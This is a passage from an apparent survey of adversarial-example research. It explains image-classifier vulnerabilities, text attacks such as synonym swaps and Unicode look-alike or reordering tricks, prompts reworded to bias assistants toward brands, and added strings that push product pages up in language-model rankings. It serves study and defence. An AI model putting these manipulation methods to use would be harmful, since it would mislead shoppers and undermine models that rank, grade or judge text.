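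Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, propose a different geometric cause. Real data occupy a thin surface inside the space of possible inputs, and a classifier can label points on that surface well while mislabelling points just off it. Each dimension the space has beyond those of the surface adds another direction that leads off the surface. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on the spheres used only points on the surface.

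### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations work because they contain real information. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Formally, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two labels, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

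E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

and robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.1, and an attacker can lower it by 0.3 in any picture. The feature helps on ordinary pictures, but under attack the average falls to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust.

To test whether networks really use them, they built a training set in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels:

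1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong label for each training picture, and perturb the picture slightly until the classifier outputs that label. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 colour steps per value if spread evenly.
3. Store the perturbed picture under the wrong label. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", and to a person it is simply a mislabelled dog.
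4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the wrong labels at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that replaced each category's label with the next one, so all the dogs received the same wrong label. They repeated the experiment on photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad groups. The table gives the accuracy in step 5.

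| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the stricter test, because a classifier that had learned what dogs look like would give them the wrong label. The new classifier labelled ordinary dogs correctly more often than the rule would suggest, so it must have learned "dog" from faint patterns in pictures of something else.

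As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on fragile patterns. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and to 5.8% with the fixed rule. The new classifier trained with the fixed rule had mostly learned the rule itself, and gave ordinary pictures the next category's label 65.5% of the time.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They adjusted unrelated pictures until an adversarially trained network represented each one much as it represented a chosen training picture. This kept the patterns that the robust network used and made the others useless for predicting the label. With only the data changed, ordinary training produced a fairly robust network. Its accuracy was 85.4% on unaltered pictures and 48.2% under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% under attack for a network trained on the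 original pictures.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a classifier on the random-label set using only ten simple features that he could prove robust. It scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures, so robust features explain part of the original result for that set. When trained on the fixed-rule set, the same kind of classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the original 43.7% for that set is the better evidence for fragile patterns.

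*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the training data.

### Errors of training

Another reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), showed that some adversarial inputs contain no such patterns. He looked for perturbations that fool one network f while leaving ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, with the right answer:

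minimise loss of f for the wrong label + average loss of the ten others for the right label.

A perturbation containing a pattern that generally indicates "cat" would also push the ten other networks towards "cat", which the second term penalises. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Result | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
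|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New classifier's accuracy, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New classifier's accuracy, labels moved by the rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The inputs fooled their target model almost every time, but a classifier trained on them learned almost nothing about the true categories. The inputs exploit peculiarities of the target model's particular weights.

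Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to find. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and a simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained a network on 10,000 pictures, 10% of them with the wrong label, until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

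Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results. They had meant only that standard attacks often exploit useful patterns, not that every adversarial input does. They also argued that fixing training errors won't remove the weakness as long as networks rely on such patterns, and the fixed-rule experiment supports them on this point. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls inputs that don't exploit useful patterns "adversarial bugs".

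### Features that share directions

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. Each layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. ResNet-18, a standard image network, computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 labels from a list of 512 numbers, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

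Overlap causes interference. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 200 others. An ordinary picture that activates three of them at full strength adds 0.3 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 200 at a strength of only 0.05 adds 1.0, as much as if feature j itself were fully present.

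Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether adversarial inputs arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to hold them, so the features overlap. They used small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. Networks that stored more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training made them store fewer. In ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. A tool for separating a network's activity into individual features worked better on adversarially trained versions, which suggests less overlap. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial inputs, but nobody knows how to change it directly in a real network, so their evidence shows at most that it contributes.

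Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict the best attack on a small network. Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbation. The similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions scored 0. When they gave the network one dimension per class, so that nothing had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs.

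They then made an image classifier pass all its information about CIFAR-10's ten categories through two numbers. The overlaps between categories predicted how an attack would shift the scores of categories other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-number network also got only 58.7% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 89.3%, so the strongest result comes from a network too inaccurate for practical use. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but isn't the only possible cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their image experiments measure correlations with overlaps in the final layer and don't test the theory on features deeper inside the network.

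Gorton and Lewis offer another interpretation of the Ilyas experiment, based on superposition. They suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, and that the new classifier learns from these combinations.

### What the same changes do to people

If fragile patterns are real regularities in photographs, people might respond to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave ten networks an added layer that imitates the eye's blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, then crafted perturbations against all ten at once. They showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The budget of 32/255 was large enough to notice, but people with unlimited time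 generally still recognised the animal.

Because any strong noise might cause mistakes in such a short time, the team also tested the same perturbation upside down as a control. The flipped version changed the answers of networks not used to craft it on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In a further test, with a slightly larger budget of 40/255, neither label was correct. For example, someone might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attacker's label more often than chance, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

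Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same brief-viewing experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They found that errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control. Another group, given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, still got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The large perturbations may therefore have hidden some useful detail.

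Their main experiments capped the changes at 2 to 16 colour steps and set no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose based on the object alone. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far choices moved from 50% in the direction the networks predicted.

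| The two versions | Participants | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed to look more, or less, like what it shows | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards another label, or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards one wrong label, or towards a different one | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each comparison addresses a weakness in another. In the first, people might prefer the sharper picture. Mirroring the perturbation keeps its strength the same, but one version may still look more distorted. In the last, participants might see two versions of an omelette and be asked which looked more like a cat. Their choices changed with the label in the question, so they can't just have been picking the clearer or less distorted picture.

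At the smallest budget, two colour steps, people in the last experiment chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to create the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was real but tiny, and it appeared only because they were asked a question that the visible object couldn't settle. In ordinary viewing, people would still see a perturbed picture of an omelette as an omelette.

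Earlier studies conflicted on whether people and networks agree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate a network's wrong label, even for images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and found that agreement fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled for such factors. The paired pictures are better evidence of a shared sensitivity because both versions have the same underlying content.

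A perturbation can therefore influence people slightly without their noticing it, so its influence and its detectability need separate measurements. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could use such changes to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy to a large audience, but they tested only categories of objects and animals.

Perturbations from two quite different kinds of network both shifted people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of photographs. That fits the fragile-pattern explanation better than the idea that the errors are peculiar to one network.

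### Transfer and larger models

The explanations lead to different predictions about transfer, which is when an input crafted to fool one network also fools others. If networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, an input that exploits those patterns should fool many of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by inputs crafted against the original network. If an input instead exploits errors peculiar to one network, it shouldn't transfer, and Nakkiran's inputs almost never did.

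Superposition predicts that attacks will transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues varied the overlap by changing which features tended to occur together in the training data. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when features were linked in pairs, and to 98% when links among all the features forced nearly identical arrangements. The geometric bound limits the distance to the nearest error but not its direction, so it doesn't by itself explain why two networks would share an error.

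If the geometric explanation is right, larger models become more robust only as they make fewer mistakes, and then slowly. By the formula for the spheres, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% puts the nearest error only about 1.6 times as far away. If fragile patterns are the cause, size alone shouldn't help, because training rewards a larger network for using them too. If the cause is overfitting, more and cleaner data should help, but a larger network that memorises wrong labels may be no better. If the cause is superposition, extra dimensions help only if the network doesn't fill them with more features.

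There is little evidence on how size affects robustness. Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies in which networks trained on more pictures resisted attacks better, but more data could help for several of these reasons. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, expect robust training to need more examples because it discards the information in fragile patterns. Gorton and Lewis argue that robust training also reduces how many features a network can store, which would explain why Mądry's team needed larger networks for it. Both arguments are about networks trained to resist attacks and don't imply that ordinary models will become robust just by growing.

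## From 2018: text altered so that readers pass over it

The smallest possible edit to a text is one character, so text can't be changed as slightly as a pixel's brightness can. A text attack therefore needs edits that readers skip over, take for normal wording or can't see on the screen.

### Changing letters

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to decide which letters to change. They attacked a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. It represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which character it is. Replacing "d" with "P" turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

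gain ≈ slope for "P" − slope for "d".

One gradient calculation gives the slopes for every character at every position, including characters that aren't in the text. For a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, this is enough to rank all 13,800 possible single-character replacements. The ranking is a rough estimate, because replacing a character is too large a change for slopes to predict accurately. The attack therefore recalculates the gradient after each edit and follows the ten most promising series of edits in parallel.

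The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters. For more than 90% of the articles, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. Sometimes one letter was enough, as when changing "mood" to "mooP" moved an article's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. The classifier works out a word's embedding from its letters, so a misspelt word can end up close to an unrelated one. The words nearest to "taln", altered from "talk", were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent".

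Crowd workers coped much better. Their median accuracy in naming the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. The typos had left the meaning intact, but some, such as "mooP", are hard to miss, and the workers weren't asked whether they had noticed any.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained the classifier on such edits, which lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. The classifier's error rate on ordinary articles fell slightly too, from 8.3% to 7.7%, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures.

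### Replacing words with near-synonyms

A correctly spelt word attracts less attention than a typo. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. The strongest model it targeted was BERT, a language model that researchers train further for tasks such as classification. The attacker needs only the probability that the model gives each label, not the model's gradients.

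TextFooler compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the probability of the right label falls. The further it falls, the more important the word. Skip words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the most important word and find up to 50 others with similar embeddings. These embeddings come from a special set that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
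3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that change the embedding of the whole sentence too much.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise, choose the one that lowers the probability of the right label most, and go on to the next word.

One of their examples comes from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack replaced three words, and the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive. The table shows how such an attack proceeds. The replacements are real, but the probabilities and order are invented for illustration.

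| Version of the sentence | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 |
| Without "contrived" | 0.60 |
| Without "totally" | 0.80 |
| Without "situations" | 0.85 |
| "contrived" replaced by "engineered" | 0.72 |
| "totally" also replaced by "fully" | 0.58 |
| "situations" also replaced by "circumstances" | 0.44 |

Deleting "contrived" lowers the probability of "negative" most, so the attack replaces that word first. After the third replacement, "positive" is the more likely label and the attack stops, though a person would still read the sentence as a complaint.

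The next table gives BERT's accuracy on 1,000 texts of each kind.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
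| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The ranking in step 1 matters a lot. When Jin and colleagues picked the words to change at random instead, BERT still got 68.3% of the short reviews right. Transfer was weak, at least on long reviews, where the altered texts that fooled BERT fooled two other models only about 15% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also checked the altered texts with people, but used only two judges for each task. On 100 short reviews, the judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. Agreement was 85% on pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other and exact meaning matters more. For example, changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects whether a review is positive, but it can affect whether one sentence follows from another.

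### Whether the meaning survives

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) argued that many of these successes shouldn't count. It listed four constraints that an attack on text may have to meet, depending on its purpose: preserving the meaning, keeping the grammar correct, changing few characters and giving readers no reason for suspicion. TextFooler and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, were supposed to meet all four.

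Earlier researchers had often asked people how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues thought this too lenient, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before. In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, but many people would also read the new wording as negative.

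Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Texts | Meaning preserved (1–5), original limits | Tighter limits | Attack success rate, original limits | Tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
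| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs from picture captions | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs from mixed sources | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, the success rate on short film reviews rose back to 52.9%. TextFooler's apparent advantage over GeneticAttack had come from accepting worse synonyms. Under the same limits, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, though it needed far more queries.

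The tighter limits probably also reject some good replacements, so the drop may overstate the problem. The classifiers are still vulnerable, since an attacker who can try many texts doesn't need a high success rate. One attack that met the tighter limits changed only "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's answer went from negative to positive.

*BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gave a harsher assessment of four word-replacement attacks on BERT, estimating that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not preserve the meaning. The share can be so high partly because one bad replacement is enough to change a text's meaning. If each replacement had an even chance of keeping the meaning, a text with five replacements would keep its meaning only about 3% of the time.

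*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest of these reader studies, covered nine word-replacement attacks on reviews of up to 50 words. The researchers left out letter changes because people spot them easily and spelling checkers can often undo them. Each of the 378 participants first read five original and five altered texts, one at a time. They judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Even for the attack that raised the least suspicion, the figure was 46.5%.

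Participants gave the right label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts, but their accuracy on altered texts varied widely by attack. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, close to the figure for the originals, although 61.5% of its texts looked altered. For two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, it was 55.4%, little better than chance. When an attack like these changes a classifier's answer, the new answer may be correct for the altered text.

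Participants were less likely to suspect an altered text when they saw a grammatical error in it (44.6%) than when they saw none (73.0%). Their suspicion depended far more on clarity. They suspected 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they found unclear and 25.5% of those they found very clear.

Participants knew that a program might have replaced some words, so they probably noticed more replacements than someone reading reviews to choose a film would. Dyrmishi and colleagues still have good evidence against calling these attacks imperceptible. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that TextFooler's replacements also made a task harder for people. Crowd workers' accuracy on the altered pairs of questions fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

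### The same text on screen, different characters in the file

Morris and colleagues wrote that two different texts can never be entirely indistinguishable. On paper that is true. But a computer stores text as a series of numbers, one for each character, and different series can look the same on screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this to alter text without changing a visible word. They tested four kinds of change in Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers:

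- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen, but the model still receives them.
- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, are different characters with the same shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a".
- Reordering uses control characters that exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear within English text. They make the screen show characters in a different order from the one in the file.
- Deletion adds a character followed by a backspace. The screen shows neither, and the model receives both.

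Language models look up words or pieces of words in a fixed list. If the "i" in "contrived" is a Cyrillic look-alike, the word no longer matches its entry. The model may break it into unfamiliar pieces or replace it with a marker for unknown text. A classifier could therefore miss the most important word in the film review above, while a reader would notice no change.

The attack needs only the model's outputs. It starts with 32 random sets of changes, each written as a list of numbers that says where the changes go. In every round it combines three sets, a, b and c, into a new one, roughly

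new set = a + F · (b − c),

where F controls how far the new set moves away from a. The new set replaces an old one if it brings the model closer to the attacker's goal. Ten rounds were usually plenty.

Boucher and colleagues made an emotion classifier give a chosen label in up to 79.2% of cases with five changes per text. They targeted each of its six labels in turn, including the one it already gave, so about 17% of cases would have counted as successes without any attack. Invisible characters had no effect on this classifier, perhaps because it discards them before processing the text. On sentence pairs with three possible labels, the attack's success rate reached 80.0% with access to the model's probabilities and 79.6% with access only to the label. A third of these cases would have counted as successes without any attack.

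Such changes could mislead people who use translation software. When "paypal" was written with a Cyrillic "a", Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father". In another example, the English text on screen was a request to send money to account 1234, but the file stored the digits in reverse order, so the French translation named account 4321. Someone who checked the English text would have seen nothing wrong. Inputs crafted against Google's translation service also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa.

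These attacks have practical limits. How closely look-alike characters resemble the originals depends on the font. Backspaces rarely survive copying and pasting, so attackers usually have to send the text to the model themselves. The changes are also much easier for a program to find than a bad synonym, because the unusual characters are in the file. Software can remove invisible characters, replace look-alikes with their common equivalents and put reordered text into the order shown on the screen. Boucher and colleagues also tried turning the text into a picture and reading it back with text-recognition software. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most look-alikes, but it lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%.

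*Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that attackers were already putting invisible characters into phishing links in 2018. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used encoding changes to manipulate results on Google and Bing. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tested the same four kinds of change on GPT models that read source code.

### Prompts that favour a brand

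When an assistant answers in free text, an attacker can aim for something subtler than a wrong label, such as making it mention one company more often. Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Whisperer*, studied an attacker who supplies the prompt. Many chatbots suggest prompts, and websites publish collections of them. If someone uses a stranger's prompt, a few chosen words in it can bias the answer, even though nobody has tampered with the model.

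Lin and colleagues wrote their own lists of synonyms because existing dictionaries gave odd results. One offered "raw" for "newest", as in "the raw smartphone". A single prompt could have 6,144 versions, too many to test by generating answers to each. They therefore scored each version with a loss:

loss = −log P(the answer starts with a word from T).

T is a set of words that point to the brand, such as "MacBook" and "Apple". The attack picks the version with the lowest loss. Calculating the loss requires the model's probabilities, but an attacker without them could generate answers to some of the versions and count the mentions of the brand.

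The researchers tested six open models and generated 1,000 answers to each prompt. For brands that a model already mentioned in 0.1% to 50% of its answers, the attack increased mentions by an average of only 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest increase for any prompt was 78.3 points. In a request for a games console, replacing "ultimate" with "superior" and "diverse" with "dissimilar" made one version of Llama 3 mention Xbox 55.9 points more often in long answers. An attacker can test prompts first and publish only the most effective ones, so the average understates the risk. But a careful reader might wonder about the odd phrase "dissimilar gaming options".

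Full paraphrases had larger effects. Gemma, one of the six models, never named the brand Instant Pot in response to one request for a pressure cooker and always named it in response to another. But the two requests specified somewhat different features, so an honest adviser might also answer them differently.

To find out whether people notice, Lin and colleagues showed each of 845 participants one prompt and then one answer. Half saw an ordinary prompt and half an altered one. The six pairs of prompts came from different product categories and were among those with the strongest effects. The table shows how many participants said that the answer recommended the attacker's brand, and how many would choose it.

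| Product | Saw the brand recommended, ordinary prompt | Altered prompt | Would choose it, ordinary prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 33.8% | 80.0% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Internet provider | 46.2% | 78.2% | 23.9% | 39.1% |
| Parcel delivery | 22.7% | 58.6% | 10.6% | 41.4% |
| Games console | 18.3% | 64.8% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Investment platform | 38.0% | 58.4% | 14.1% | 40.3% |
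| Laptop | 61.3% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 7.1% |

The differences for laptops and internet providers were small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated the prompts and answers for qualities such as clarity, bias and whether anything stood out. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the ratings for the two versions were statistically equivalent. Only one comparison clearly went against the attacker, in which participants found the altered console prompt less clear.

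This is better evidence of an unnoticed attack than the synonym studies provide, because the same experiment measured both what people noticed and what they chose. Participants saw only one version, as a real user would, but they were imagining a purchase. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants of 2026, so the figures don't show how strongly those assistants would react.

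It is often unclear why a particular synonym works. Lin and colleagues suspect that some words work because they occur close to a brand name in the training data. When a prompt asked for a "reliable" streaming service, the models almost always recommended Netflix, which people online often describe as reliable. The researchers couldn't find such a link for every successful prompt.

### Text written for a model that ranks or grades

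A seller can influence a shopping assistant's answer by changing his own product page, without controlling the shopper's question. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024) describes an assistant that receives the question together with a list of products. The seller adds a short string to his product's description. The string starts as placeholder symbols, which the attack replaces step by step, guided by gradients, until the model is likely to begin its answer with that product's name. On open models such as Llama 2, the added string greatly increased the product's chance of appearing first in the answer.

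Gradient searches tend to produce text that no person would write. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *GhostPrompt*, computed strings that push a vision-language model towards a chosen answer whatever picture the user supplies. They raised the success rate by more than 30% over earlier methods on models such as LLaVA. Although their search included a term that favours coherent text, one of the resulting prompts still ends in a run of unrelated words, so anyone who read it would see that something was wrong.

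Newer tests therefore have a language model write the text. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), an attacking model adds up to 60 words to a product description, receives the product's new rank, and tries again. The text has to read like ordinary sales copy, so it may not address the AI or use words such as "best" or "recommend". A second model judges whether the description is meant to influence a ranking system. *MPMA* (2025) applies a similar idea to the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects assistants to outside tools. Its attack prompts a model to remove the obvious exaggerations from a promotional description while keeping it at the top of the ranking.

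The boundary between marketing and an attack is unclear. *E-GEO* (2025) tells the rewriting model to keep the facts and change only the presentation, for example by reordering the text or using rarer words. If a product rises after such a rewrite, the ranking depends on something a careful buyer would ignore, but the buyer has read nothing false. *GEO-Bench* uses instructions that call for "credible-sounding" benefits and guarantees but don't require them to be true, and a shopper can't tell an invented guarantee from a real one by reading it.

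A model that ranks products is grading text, so an attacker who can see the scores could use the same kind of search against a model that marks essays or compares two answers. An automatic judge that looks for manipulation has the same problem, because it has to read text the attacker wrote.

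## From 2018: measuring whether people notice

Testing whether people notice an attack takes time and money, so most researchers capped the perturbation's size, as measured by an Lp-norm, and assumed people would overlook any change within the cap. In 2018 Sharif, Bauer and Reiter objected to this assumption in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that two pictures can look alike even when the Lp-norm of their difference is large, and look different even when it is small.

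### What a budget leaves out

A slight rotation, like a sideways shift, changes a picture's values greatly. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a turn of two degrees moves the corners by more than five pixels, and along a sharp edge a value can jump from nearly black to nearly white. People see a photograph taken with a slightly tilted camera. But a change of only eight steps may be invisible in a lawn and show as grain in a clear sky.

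Two attacks with the same budget can also alter a picture by very different amounts overall. *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) compared ten attacks on the image network ResNet-50, five of which are in the table. A higher PSNR or SSIM, or a lower LPIPS, means the altered picture is closer to the original. These similarity scores are explained below.

| Attack | Largest change, in steps out of 255 | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
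|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 8 | 33.5 | 0.883 | 0.0517 |
| SSAH | 8 | 43.7 | 0.991 | 0.0021 |
| AdvDrop | 16 | 41.9 | 0.987 | 0.0061 |
| PerC-AL | 33 | 46.4 | 0.989 | 0.0029 |
| AdvAD | 3 | 51.8 | 0.998 | 0.0005 |

SSAH confines its changes to fine detail. Its largest change is about the same as projected gradient descent's, but its average squared change is about a tenth as large. PerC-AL limits perceived differences in colour. It moves some values by 33 steps but stays closer to the original on all three scores. AdvAD, the team's own method, was allowed eight steps and used fewer than three on average.

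Tests with people can also contradict the assumption that a tighter limit on pixel changes makes a patch harder to notice. Dutta and Zhang compared their hidden patch, which has no limit on how far a pixel value may change, with a patch limited to changes of 16/255. Participants picked out the limited patch in 94.5% of cases and the unlimited one in 4.2%. The unlimited patch is hidden in texture and makes pixels lighter or darker while keeping their basic colour.

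### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the average squared change, or MSE:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

The result is in decibels, and each increase of 10 decibels means the MSE is ten times smaller. The formula doesn't account for where the changes are or what pattern they form. Brightening a whole picture by five steps gives a PSNR of 34.2, and so does moving each value up or down by five steps at random. Few people would notice the brightening, but the random changes add grain to every smooth surface.

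SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two pictures one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂)).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the window in each picture. The variances v₁ and v₂ measure contrast, and the covariance c measures how well the two patterns match. The small constants k₁ and k₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The usual version works on greyscale copies of the pictures, so it misses many colour changes.

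The picture's score is the average over all windows, so a small visible patch barely lowers it. Dutta and Zhang's limited patch covered 14% of the picture and scored about 0.8 within that area, so the whole picture would score about 0.97 if the rest were untouched. That is better than the 0.883 for projected gradient descent in the table, even though people nearly always spotted the patch. Dutta and Zhang therefore also report scores for the patch area alone.

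LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two pictures through an image network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looked closer to an original. This makes it more flexible than a fixed formula, but it relies on a neural network, and adversarial inputs exploit the ways such networks respond differently from people.

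All three scores also need the original picture, which people who come across a photograph online rarely have.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose participants in a study flag 42% of the altered pictures. This hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered pictures they flag. If they flag 42% of those too, they can't tell the altered pictures from the unaltered ones.

Detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every picture looks odd to some degree, that the degree varies along a bell curve, and that alteration shifts the curve upwards. A viewer flags a picture when it looks odder than some personal threshold. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is the viewer's sensitivity, called d-prime:

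d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, as in the formula for the certified radius. With 42% hits and 30% false alarms,

d′ = −0.20 − (−0.52) ≈ 0.3,

which is close to guessing. With 10% false alarms, the same hit rate gives

d′ = −0.20 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.1,

so these viewers can see a fair amount. A cautious viewer has fewer hits and fewer false alarms than a suspicious one, but both may have the same d′.

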